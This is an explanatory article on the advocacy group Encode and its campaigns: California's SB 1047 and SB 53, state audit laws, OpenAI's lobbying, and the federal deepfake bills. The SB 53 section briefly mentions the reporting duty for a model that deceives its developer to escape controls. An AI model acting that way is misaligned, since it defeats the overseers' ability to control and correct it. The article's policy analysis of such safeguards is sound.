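# Encode's newsletter, blog and campaign writing on AI

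## What is Encode, and what does it publish?

Encode is a small American advocacy group that campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in July 2020, when she was 15, and for several years it was mainly a network of high-school and college students. It now has a professional staff, mostly in Washington, that helps write bills and lobbies for them in Congress and state capitals. Much of its recent work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, which companies train with very large amounts of computing power. Encode worries that these models could cause mass death or very large damage, either because somebody deliberately misuses one or because people lose control of it.

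Encode has published a few long documents, but it writes most of its material to support its lobbying, with a particular bill, lawsuit or official in mind. It typically produces press releases, coalition letters (public letters to lawmakers that many organisations sign) and amicus briefs (legal arguments that someone outside a court case files with the court). It has no regular newsletter.

### From student chapters to a professional staff

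Encode began as a campaign against Proposition 25, a November 2020 ballot measure in California that would have replaced cash bail with risk scores. Cash bail keeps defendants in jail until trial unless they can pay a deposit. Under the measure, an algorithm would have estimated how likely each defendant was to skip court or commit another crime. Encode Justice objected on its older website that such algorithms were biased and that the measure would expand their use. The measure lost by 13 percentage points. Encode Justice was a four-month-old student group and can't have contributed much to that margin. It claimed only to have helped, alongside other Californian groups.

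By the group's own account, the students went on to build more than 50 self-governing chapters, run AI workshops with their own curriculum, and contribute to local ordinances restricting surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle. In a June 2024 interview with EFF, the digital-rights organisation, Siri M., who led the North Carolina students, described lobbying the Cary town council to pass a model bill on police surveillance from the American Civil Liberties Union, collecting students' testimony about surveillance in schools, and publishing a memo on the state's technology politics for legislators and reporters. The next planned step was a national campaign for legislation on facial recognition. This is local, fairly concrete civil-liberties work on harm from systems already in use.

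By then the group's leaders were also worried about more capable AI. Encode Justice wrote on the same website that the consequences might be "existential" if AI came to surpass people at most tasks. It called the dispute between people who work on present harms and people who prepare for future ones a "false choice", and it had issued a joint statement on this point with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about extreme risks from AI.

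Revanur explained the change in a May 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. In 2020 she thought the main danger was that AI "wouldn't be good enough", and that officials would defer to biased or unreliable systems for the sake of efficiency. Her friends' arguments for taking more powerful systems seriously didn't persuade her. Then ChatGPT came out during her first year of college, and using language models every day convinced her that she had been wrong about what the technology could do. She is now frightened that society underestimates it. The two worries arguably have a common root, since both involve people gradually handing decisions over to machines, but she now worries that the machines will be too strong rather than too weak.

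The organisation changed for a more practical reason. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that unpaid volunteers could get a lot of people to ring their member of Congress, but Encode found it hard to turn that energy into political results, and the network was no longer worth the effort of maintaining. Meanwhile, Encode could influence legislation in California by sponsoring bills. A bill's sponsor there is an outside organisation that formally backs it and often helps to draft it, while the legislator who introduces it is its author. Encode co-sponsored two AI safety bills: SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed in 2025. Revanur says co-sponsorship let Encode take part in many of the negotiations over the text. Campus chapters aren't suited to that work because it requires people who know a bill line by line.

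Encode dropped "Justice" from its name some time in 2024. It signed its big policy platform that May as Encode Justice, but by the end of the year its press releases used "Encode", with at least one lapse into the old name.

In August 2026 Encode listed ten people on its home page. Seven work in Washington, and the other three are in San Francisco (Revanur, now president), Sacramento and Boston. Two have the title of counsel, three are policy advisors, and one directs policy in California. None of the ten has a title related to chapters, members or volunteers. The first of the "recent wins" on the same page is an Illinois law that requires third-party audits, in which an independent body checks a company's safety practices.

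### The newsletter, the blog and the press page

The newsletter dates from Encode's student years, when the group was called Encode Justice and set it up on Substack as "a periodical roundup" of its community's activities. The *Encode Justice* entry in Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists four posts in all: a "Coming soon" notice, highlights for February and for May, and an invitation to an event in Brooklyn on 30 July. The directory dates them only as "4 years ago", which suggests 2022. Judging by their titles and opening lines, the posts were notices for members, including one for an evening at Boston's Museum of Science, rather than arguments about policy. There is no sign of a regular newsletter since. The group also had a blog on Medium, which is even harder to trace.

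Encode later moved to publishing on its own website. In September 2025 it headed its blog "Stories, policy analysis, and latest work from the Encode community", though the blog had less policy analysis than either of the other two. Around the turn of 2025 Encode was posting press releases, a statement on the Paris AI summit, news of its complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about the companion app Replika, links to articles its staff had written elsewhere, registration for an AI course for teachers, and two policy briefs. Most of the posts respond to recent events. They closely follow the form of a press release, with a headline that names Encode, a few paragraphs on the event, a quotation from a member of staff that reporters can reuse, and a closing paragraph headed "About Encode".

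By 2026 the website also had a press page, where most of the writing is by other people. One run of ten items consists of six news articles from other outlets, two interviews, a notice of a talk at Harvard and a joint press release for a petition. Only the press release is even partly Encode's writing, and five other groups also signed it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, speaks for it in four of the six articles, usually for a paragraph or two in a story about someone else. The page is a fair guide to how often reporters call Encode, but the longer documents are more useful for learning what Encode thinks and why.

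### *AI 2030*

*AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), the student organisation's fullest statement of what it wanted, came out in May 2024, just before a summit of governments in Seoul. It listed 22 things that governments and companies should do by the end of the decade. Its five authors, who were between 19 and 22, argued that young people should be heard because they will live longest with what today's leaders decide.

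The 22 recommendations fall under five headings. Nine concern trust and human connection. The authors wanted political advertisers to disclose AI-generated material, and companies to label what their models produce, tell users when they are talking to a machine, let them opt out of built-in chatbots, and limit deepfakes. They singled out non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images of a person, real or AI-generated, shared without that person's consent. Four recommendations deal with discrimination, and include public impact assessments and independent audits for systems that affect people's rights. The three on the economy are to fund research on tools that enhance workers instead of replacing them, create a global retraining fund, and consider ideas such as a universal basic income. The two on weapons are a treaty against fully autonomous offensive weapons and investment in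 AI for peacekeeping.

Catastrophic risk comes last, among four recommendations on international cooperation. The most ambitious is a global authority that would set safety standards, limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities, monitor the movement of computing hardware around the world, and have the means to enforce its rules. Recommendation 22 matters most for Encode's later history. Under it, governments would act at home without waiting for a world body, by tracking the training of foundation models (large general-purpose systems), requiring evaluations of the most advanced ones, and making negligent developers liable. SB 1047 was an attempt to do something like this in a single state.

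The authors argue mostly by example, and some of their examples are weak. They describe a fake recording of a Slovak party leader apparently planning to buy votes, which spread two days before an election that the party lost, but they offer no evidence that the recording caused the loss. A stronger example is the AI system for drug discovery that turned out to be able to suggest tens of thousands of lethal chemical agents, though turning a suggested molecule into a weapon would take much more work.

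The breadth of *AI 2030* helped it attract allies. *AI 2030 AI policy roadmap*, a forum post from about a day after the launch, reported over 300 signatories. They included Margaret Mitchell, chief AI ethics scientist at the company Hugging Face, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee known for warnings about superhuman AI. The two came from opposite sides of a debate that Encode Justice had called a false choice. Audrey Tang, who was just leaving office as Taiwan's digital minister, praised the group's "comprehensive approach" in the South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*. The drawback of this approach is that no goal takes priority, so a legislator with time for only one bill could not have learned from *AI 2030* which one to write.

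Encode has since ranked its priorities in *Our values and priorities*, from August 2026, which lists three: preventing AI-enabled catastrophe, keeping children and families safe online, and preventing extreme concentration of power. The list leaves out the retraining fund, the weapons treaty and algorithmic bias, the cause Encode was founded on. Encode covers work separately in *Game Plan*, a guide for young workers.

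### The brief on China and technical standards

*First Tier Companies Make Standards*, posted around the start of 2025, is the closest thing to a think-tank paper on Encode's blog. The title comes from a Chinese saying that third-tier companies make products, second-tier companies make technology and first-tier companies make standards. A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as the one that lets any DVD play in any DVD player.

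Encode begins by explaining why standards are valuable. Companies whose patented technology goes into a standard can collect licence fees from everyone who builds to it. In 1999 a group of Chinese manufacturers and government bodies began developing a rival to the DVD. The rival never sold much, but it gave them the leverage to negotiate lower royalties than they were paying on the original. Standards can also carry political choices. Encode gives the example of a set of internet protocols that Huawei proposed in 2019 to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms. The protocols included a "shut up command" that would let a government cut off an individual's access. The proposal failed, but Encode reports that Huawei is developing the system with partner countries anyway.

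A comparison of how the two countries approach standards follows. American companies write standards largely among themselves, while the Chinese government directs and funds the work. It favours the ITU, where governments make up more of the membership and where it can seek support from countries in its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. It also seeks senior posts, and China holds 19 leadership positions in the main standards body for mobile phones, against 12 for the United States. Local authorities subsidise firms that propose standards, and academics can earn bonuses and credit towards promotion. The United States has neglected its own standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). More than 60% of NIST's facilities fall short of federal standards for building conditions, and in 12 years it has put $4.3 million into university teaching on standards.

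Encode proposes four remedies:

- Congress should fund NIST properly and pass the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation to bring the agency private and philanthropic money.
- The government should speed up visas for people attending standards meetings, so that more of the meetings can take place in America.
- It should designate and fund universities that do outstanding work on standards.
- It should coordinate with allies.

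Standard-setting itself, Encode insists, should stay in private hands.

The brief's recommendations are modest, and one could support them all without accepting its account of the problem, which is weaker. Encode concedes that China's subsidies have produced many low-quality proposals, so a count of proposals measures effort better than influence. Tim Rühlig, a China specialist whom Encode quotes at length, thinks that only a "tiny share" of Chinese standards reflects authoritarian values, although he adds that those few could matter a great deal once they became international. The figure near the top of the brief, that standards and regulations affect 93% of world trade, covers all products, and AI accounts for only a small part of it. Encode's worry in this brief is that China will win, and it hardly mentions loss of control or mass-casualty misuse, the dangers behind SB 1047.

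The blog carried this brief next to another, *Bridging International AI Governance*, in which Encode urged rich countries to bring the Global South into decisions about AI so that its voices would be "actively incorporated". The standards brief describes countries in the Global South mainly as votes and markets that China might capture. The two briefs seem written for different readers, though their positions don't strictly contradict each other.

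### How Encode describes itself

The "About Encode" paragraph at the end of a press release is the shortest thing Encode writes, and it shows most clearly how Encode adapts its writing to its readers. The table compares several of these paragraphs with the wording on Encode's website in the two years that followed.

| Date | Occasion | Encode's description of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Death of a teenager who had used a Character.AI chatbot | "the world's first and largest youth movement for safe and responsible artificial intelligence" |
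| December 2024 | Petition on deepfakes | The same, under the heading "About Encode Justice" |
| December 2024 | Coalition letter on deepfakes | "a youth-led organization" |
| Late December 2024 | Law on AI in nuclear command | "a leading voice in responsible AI development and national security" |
| 29 December 2024 | Amicus brief on OpenAI's restructuring | "America's leading youth voice advocating for bipartisan policies" |
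| Early 2025 | Complaint about Replika | The same |
| February 2025 | Paris AI summit | "the leading global youth voice advocating for guardrails" |
| November 2025 | Website | "advancing safeguards to strengthen American leadership in artificial intelligence" |
| August 2026 | Home page | "a small advocacy team" |

Differences in audience explain much of this variation. In the nuclear release, Encode left out young people and mentioned its extensive work with "defense and intelligence community stakeholders". Within days, in the release about OpenAI, it mentioned the youth voice again, alongside "American dominance" in AI. For Paris, only weeks after the Replika complaint, it changed "America's" to "global" and replaced the talk of American leadership with *AI 2030*. These changes came within two months, too short a time for the organisation itself to have changed that often. Some of the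 variation may be due to haste. The petition and the coalition letter were part of the same campaign in the same week, and the old name above the petition's paragraph looks as if someone pasted in older text.

Besides this tailoring, Encode's language has changed over time. The older Encode Justice website asked for "safe, equitable AI", but by autumn 2024 "responsible" had replaced "equitable". Encode began using the language of bipartisanship and American leadership in the weeks after Donald Trump's election victory. A plausible reason is that any federal AI law would soon need Republican votes and a Republican signature. The language was still there a year later, when Encode's *What We Do* opened with American leadership and didn't mention a youth movement. By August 2026 the leadership language had gone from the home page too. Encode now presents itself as "pro-human pro-AI" and says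 it fights "to make AI work for the American people".

Encode is still "youth-led" in the sense that its leaders are young. Revanur is in her early twenties, and the two co-executive directors, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, were both 22 when they helped to write *AI 2030*. But the label used to imply that Encode spoke for young people in general. *AI 2030* said that Encode Justice, with its thousand members, "represents millions of young people across the globe". Revanur no longer talks like that. She told 80,000 Hours that it is "almost impossible" for her to call herself the voice of the people, because views on AI are so varied and often half-formed, and that Encode does better to gather groups that already know what they think and let them speak. A 2026 petition in Massachusetts shows the change. Six groups were campaigning there against preemption, the overriding of state law by federal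 law. The person who spoke as a young resident came from another organisation, Design It For Us, while Billen, for Encode, spoke about children, families and workers.

"Youth-founded" would now describe Encode more accurately. Some student activity continues under the Encode name, separately from the lobbying. In May 2026, for example, a law student from Encode Canada wrote in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's column *Recess* about whether AI helps or harms law students.

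## What did Encode argue about California's SB 1047 and SB 53?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both of the California bills that Encode co-sponsored. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 requires much less of companies, and Encode has since had to justify settling for it.

### What SB 1047 would have required

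The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

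The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a crime. A developer had duties at each stage:

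- Before training, it had to protect the model from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol. The protocol had to describe its tests for dangerous abilities and say when it would order a shutdown.
- Before release, or any other use beyond training and testing, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. It could not go ahead if the risk was unreasonable.
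- Every year from 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor and publish the audit, with secrets removed.
- Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident, it had to tell the state attorney general. Theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could count even if nobody had been hurt.

The bill required developers to take "reasonable care", so a developer would not have been liable merely because its model caused a disaster. A court could compare a company's precautions with those of companies that had similarly powerful models. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model above the main threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation was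 about $10 million.

The whistleblower rules protected contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees, and covered warnings about a dangerous model even when the company had broken no law. The bill also started work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, that idea came from Economic Security California Action, one of Encode's fellow sponsors. The third sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where Nathan Calvin worked before he became Encode's general counsel.

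### The arguments over SB 1047

Encode described SB 1047 as a bill that made the largest companies take additional steps against catastrophic risk. After the veto, Sunny Gandhi, then Encode's vice president of political affairs, told The Guardian that people are outraged to hear that technology giants are building such powerful tools while resisting "simple measures to prevent catastrophic harm". Gandhi called this "a moral chasm between Silicon Valley and Main Street", and Encode chose to feature that political argument on its home page.

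There was some evidence that the public agreed. Fortune (2024) reported a YouGov poll in which nearly 80% of voters nationally supported the bill, and more than a hundred Hollywood stars had publicly supported it. But few of those voters had probably read the bill, and it was hard to call "simple", since it had more than twenty pages of rules that applied to a model from before its training until after its release.

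Elon Musk and some prominent AI researchers backed SB 1047, while Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). According to Fortune, OpenAI argued that regulation belonged to the federal government, that different rules in each state would be confusing, and that companies might leave California.

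Critics also worried about start-ups and open models. The worry about start-ups was fairly weak, because the main rules applied only once a company spent $100 million on computing for a single model. The worry about open models was stronger, because anyone can download and alter a model whose weights are published, and the developer can't take it back. The final text partly addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and by making anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning responsible for the result. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care over cheaper modifications by strangers, and stripping the safeguards from an open model usually costs far less than that. A cautious company might well have stopped publishing its largest models, which would have hurt the start-ups that build on them.

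Newsom gave a different reason. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and size, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He didn't accept OpenAI's argument about federal rules, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if it rested on evidence.

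The sponsors responded to the veto mostly by attacking the industry's influence. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, said in its press release *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the governor had forfeited the country's best chance of responsible guardrails. In Wiener's release, she blamed a "deep pocketed" industry that wanted to keep the status quo. Gandhi said in the same release that the veto was disappointing but would not stop Encode. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED that amendments had already weakened the bill so much that its value was mainly symbolic.

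There is a decent answer to Newsom's point about small models. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company can estimate how much a model will use before training begins, and the models that use the most are generally the most capable. Newsom later signed SB 53, which keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a test of company size. He probably cared at least as much about what companies had to do once they crossed the threshold as about the threshold itself.

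### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace how the state should regulate frontier models. When the group published a draft in March 2025, Encode applauded it in a release and pointed out that its recommendations on third-party audits and whistleblowers included key provisions of SB 1047. This change of tone was shrewd because Newsom had said he wanted evidence and expertise, and Encode could now cite his own experts in favour of parts of the bill he had rejected.

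Wiener built SB 53 around the group's final report, with Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project as sponsors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. The company must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days, but the law doesn't set a standard that the framework has to meet.

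A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and the languages the model supports.

Companies must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. A company has to report the theft of its model weights only if somebody dies or is hurt as a result. It must also report a model that deceives the company to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

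The law protects employees who work on these risks when they report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. It also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, but only if the legislature provides funding.

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The $10 million in some summaries comes from an earlier draft. For a company just large enough to face the fine, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but this fine doesn't apply to them.

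| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Company writes, publishes and follows its own |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; company publishes its risk assessment in summary |
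| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No rule |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | No rule |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risks |
| Largest fine | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for a repeat, if a violation does harm or threatens it | $1 million per violation |
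| CalCompute | Plan, if funded | Plan, if funded |

Several of these gaps resulted from late changes to the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists what Wiener gave up to meet opponents' concerns. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, protected contractors, and covered companies with revenue above $100 million. The committee called the result "a very light-touch approach".

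The AI company Anthropic supported SB 53 for much the same reason. Its letter to the committee contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and said the new rules would formalise what Anthropic and many of its competitors already did. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wanted more changes. They thought a $1 million penalty was too high for a paperwork error, that existing law already protected whistleblowers, and that confidential reports could leak to criminals or foreign governments. They also repeated Newsom's earlier objection that small companies can build dangerous models too. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example and said the governor's own experts had warned against thresholds based on the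 size of the developer. They were right that the bill covered too few companies.

### What Encode says it gave up

Encode explained the compromise in *Our values and priorities*, calling its work on SB 53 "bold, pragmatic, and principled". The work was bold, it said, because no American state had yet passed a law on frontier AI, and pragmatic because Encode wanted a bill that could pass. It was principled because Encode insisted that the bill require transparency about the most capable systems, including those a company uses only internally.

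In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Revanur stressed SB 53's coverage of internal use, because companies may use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. Revanur said that industry lobbyists wanted to remove this part and that Encode fought hard to keep it. The final version is useful but modest. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the state keeps them confidential. SB 1047 would have gone further by barring a company from using a model internally, except for training and testing, if the risk was unreasonable.

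Encode also came to argue for regulation in terms friendlier to the industry. In an interview that Encode reposted on its press page in 2026, the speaker compares safety rules to the brakes and seatbelts that let people drive fast, and warns that a disaster like Chernobyl would bring much harsher regulation. The speaker gives transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting as examples of rules that improve safety without adding much restriction. These examples closely match SB 53 and leave out audits and shutdown requirements, the more demanding parts of SB 1047.

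Revanur partly agrees that SB 53 changed little. Many companies were already publishing safety plans, Revanur told 80,000 Hours, and the real gain was that a large state was learning how to regulate them. The interviewer raised the concern that a weak first law might become the standard everywhere else. Revanur answered that other states find it easier to act once one has gone first, and can then go further.

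### New York, Illinois and the missing audits

New York's experience doesn't fit that answer very well. In 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The California committee noted that the version the legislature passed was tougher than SB 53 in several ways. It gave companies 72 hours to report incidents, protected contractors who blew the whistle, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences.

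Governor Kathy Hochul then had the act changed before it became law. Calvin says that OpenAI weakened it by pressing Hochul to align it with California's SB 53. If so, SB 53 limited how strong New York's law became, even if it also helped get a law passed there. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* says the laws in both states avoid new liability and massive fines.

Events in Illinois support Revanur's answer better. Encode says that industry lobbyists removed the audit rule in California, so it "lobbied to restore it in Illinois". Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in summer 2026. According to an NBC 5 Chicago report that Encode reposted, the law makes Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI systems. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report critical incidents,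 and sets fines of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later violation. Gandhi called it the strongest AI safety law in the country.

The claim is true of the audit requirement dropped from SB 53. Illinois does require audits, and because its law applies to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, Californians may benefit too. The claim is less true of the audits in SB 1047, which would have checked whether a company had taken reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. The Illinois audits don't check this if OpenAI is right to describe them as "independent verification of key disclosures". They could confirm that a company follows its safety plan even if the plan is poor.

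California still doesn't require companies to hire AI auditors. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up independent organisations to assess AI systems, but Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for them. This makes it easier for companies in California to find a qualified auditor.

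### OpenAI's strategy in the states

Calvin's complaint about OpenAI covers California as well as New York. He told Politico in May 2026 that the company had worked consistently to weaken both SB 1047 and SB 53. Calvin is not a neutral witness, since OpenAI had subpoenaed him the year before, and the committee's analysis of SB 53 doesn't list OpenAI among the registered opponents. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, confirmed much of this account. He told Politico that the company's lobbyists had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the two governors, who worried that strict rules would cost their states business. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one group had outsized influence.

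In 2024 OpenAI wanted states to leave AI regulation to Washington. With Congress deadlocked, it now encourages large states to pass similar laws that together amount to a national standard, a strategy Lehane calls "reverse federalism". Lehane says he took the model from the technology industry's work on data privacy, where lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates widely regard those laws as too favorable to the industry, so Encode had reason to be suspicious.

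OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill still surprised Calvin. He had expected the company to ask for a copy of the California and New York laws, without audits, but it endorsed the bill with audits included. He said everything OpenAI did before then had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", but this looked like "a deliberate reset". Revanur says OpenAI changed course because its employees had begun to notice and object to its lobbying, outside critics had kept up the pressure, and fighting every regulation was plainly failing.

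OpenAI has kept this new position since. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) named independent audits as one of three core elements of a state law, along with a published safety framework and incident reports. In September the company endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Forkast. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring more people for its work in the states.

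OpenAI's agreement with Encode has limits. Lehane warned states against "policy creep" beyond the three elements and wants them to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Revanur thinks even the Illinois law leaves a lot of room for improvement, and she wants Congress to go further than any state has. OpenAI would like the states to stop roughly where Illinois has, which is one reason Encode fights so hard against preemption.

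## What has Encode argued on deepfakes, chatbots and federal AI law?

In Congress, Encode has often worked on narrower problems than the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent. In late 2024 it was campaigning for two bipartisan bills against non-consensual intimate imagery.

### Two bills on deepfakes

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or made with AI. Websites and apps that host users' material must let victims report an image, and must remove it and any duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. A platform that fails to comply risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The criminal ban took effect when President Trump signed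 the act on 19 May 2025, while platforms had another year to prepare, as IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains.

The DEFIANCE Act would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue in federal court, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). They could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared such a deepfake of them without consent, asked for one and received it, or kept one intending to share it. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue from when they discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later. The right to sue would be most useful to victims who know who made the image and whose abuser can pay, while those who don't know who posted it get more help from the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

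In December 2024 Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another group that campaigns for AI regulation, sent House leaders a letter supporting both bills. More than 30 organisations signed, including the anti-sexual-violence group RAINN, the progressive Public Citizen, the conservative American Principles Project and a software trade association. That week the two groups launched a petition at StopAIFakes.com, asking the House to vote before the end of the year. The House didn't vote, so both bills lapsed and their sponsors had to start again in the new Congress.

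Encode argued for the bills almost entirely by citing harm to children. Adam Billen, then its vice president of public policy, said that AI-generated nudes "are flooding our schools and communities". Neither the release on the letter nor the one on the petition includes a figure for how many children were affected. Both bills also protect adults. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said that Congress had already "missed the boat on social media" and called the bills "easy, bipartisan solutions".

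When the Senate passed TAKE IT DOWN again in early 2025, Billen and Sunny Gandhi wrote about both bills for Tech Policy Press. Encode shared the article, headlined "Progress on an Urgent, Growing Problem", on its blog. The House passed the act by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April 2025.

### Objections to the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Civil liberties groups objected mainly to the removal rules. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, explained the problem in Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. A platform risks a large fine if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but has immunity if it removes lawful material in good faith. The safe choice is therefore to remove whatever anyone reports, or as Pfefferkorn put it, to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worried especially about false reports against trans people, sex workers who had consented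 to their images, and political speech that the administration dislikes. Trump had told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too".

Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* adds that the act doesn't require platforms to let users appeal a removal, and doesn't penalise people who make removal requests in bad faith. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* warns that abusive requests put the whole scheme's credibility at risk, so they could hurt victims too.

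EFF and other digital-rights groups also feared that the act would push services with end-to-end encryption to weaken that encryption or to scan messages before sending them. These services can't see what their users send, so they can't find a reported image and delete it.

Encode's releases on the letter and the petition answer none of these objections. Supporters' best reply is that platforms did a poor job of removing these images when the law didn't require it. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes an audit by Hindi and co-authors at the University of Michigan, which found that X removed AI-generated nudes much faster when they were reported under copyright law than under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. That is good evidence that platforms respond to legal pressure. But copyright law also lets the person who posted something contest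 its removal, and makes people liable for knowingly false notices. Congress could have put similar protections into TAKE IT DOWN and still required fast removal. The free-speech objections are a good reason to amend the act, but they don't show that victims would be better off without it.

### What has happened since

It's still hard to tell how well removal works. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the duties began on 19 May 2026, and by the deadline it had found a way to report deepfake nudes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Bluesky appeared to accept reports only from people with an account, and many victims don't have one on the site where their image appears. Checking the forms, as Indicator did, is also easier than checking whether anyone acts on them. A lot of this material circulates in private groups and disappearing messages, where victims may never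 see it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the platform duties, opened a complaints website on the first day (FTC 2026). It has also sent warning letters to 12 companies with "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC told the companies that they appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for removal requests. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) encouraged victims to complain about any platform that missed the 48-hour limit. There was no sign by late 2026 that the agency had sued a platform under the act. Techdirt wants platforms to include their removals under the act in their transparency reports. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether Pfefferkorn's fears were right, especially if they showed how many requests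 were false.

The House still hasn't voted on the DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in 2024 and again on 13 January 2026. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026), which relies on another outlet's reporting from unnamed sources, says House Republican leaders held the bill back to deny a victory to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its House sponsor and a possible presidential candidate. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). If the House doesn't vote before it adjourns in December, supporters will have to start over.

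Free-speech groups find the DEFIANCE Act easier to support. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, an appeal from the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, argues that the bill is specific enough to protect online speech from censorship. The bill targets the people who make and spread deepfakes, so platforms have much less reason to remove lawful material.

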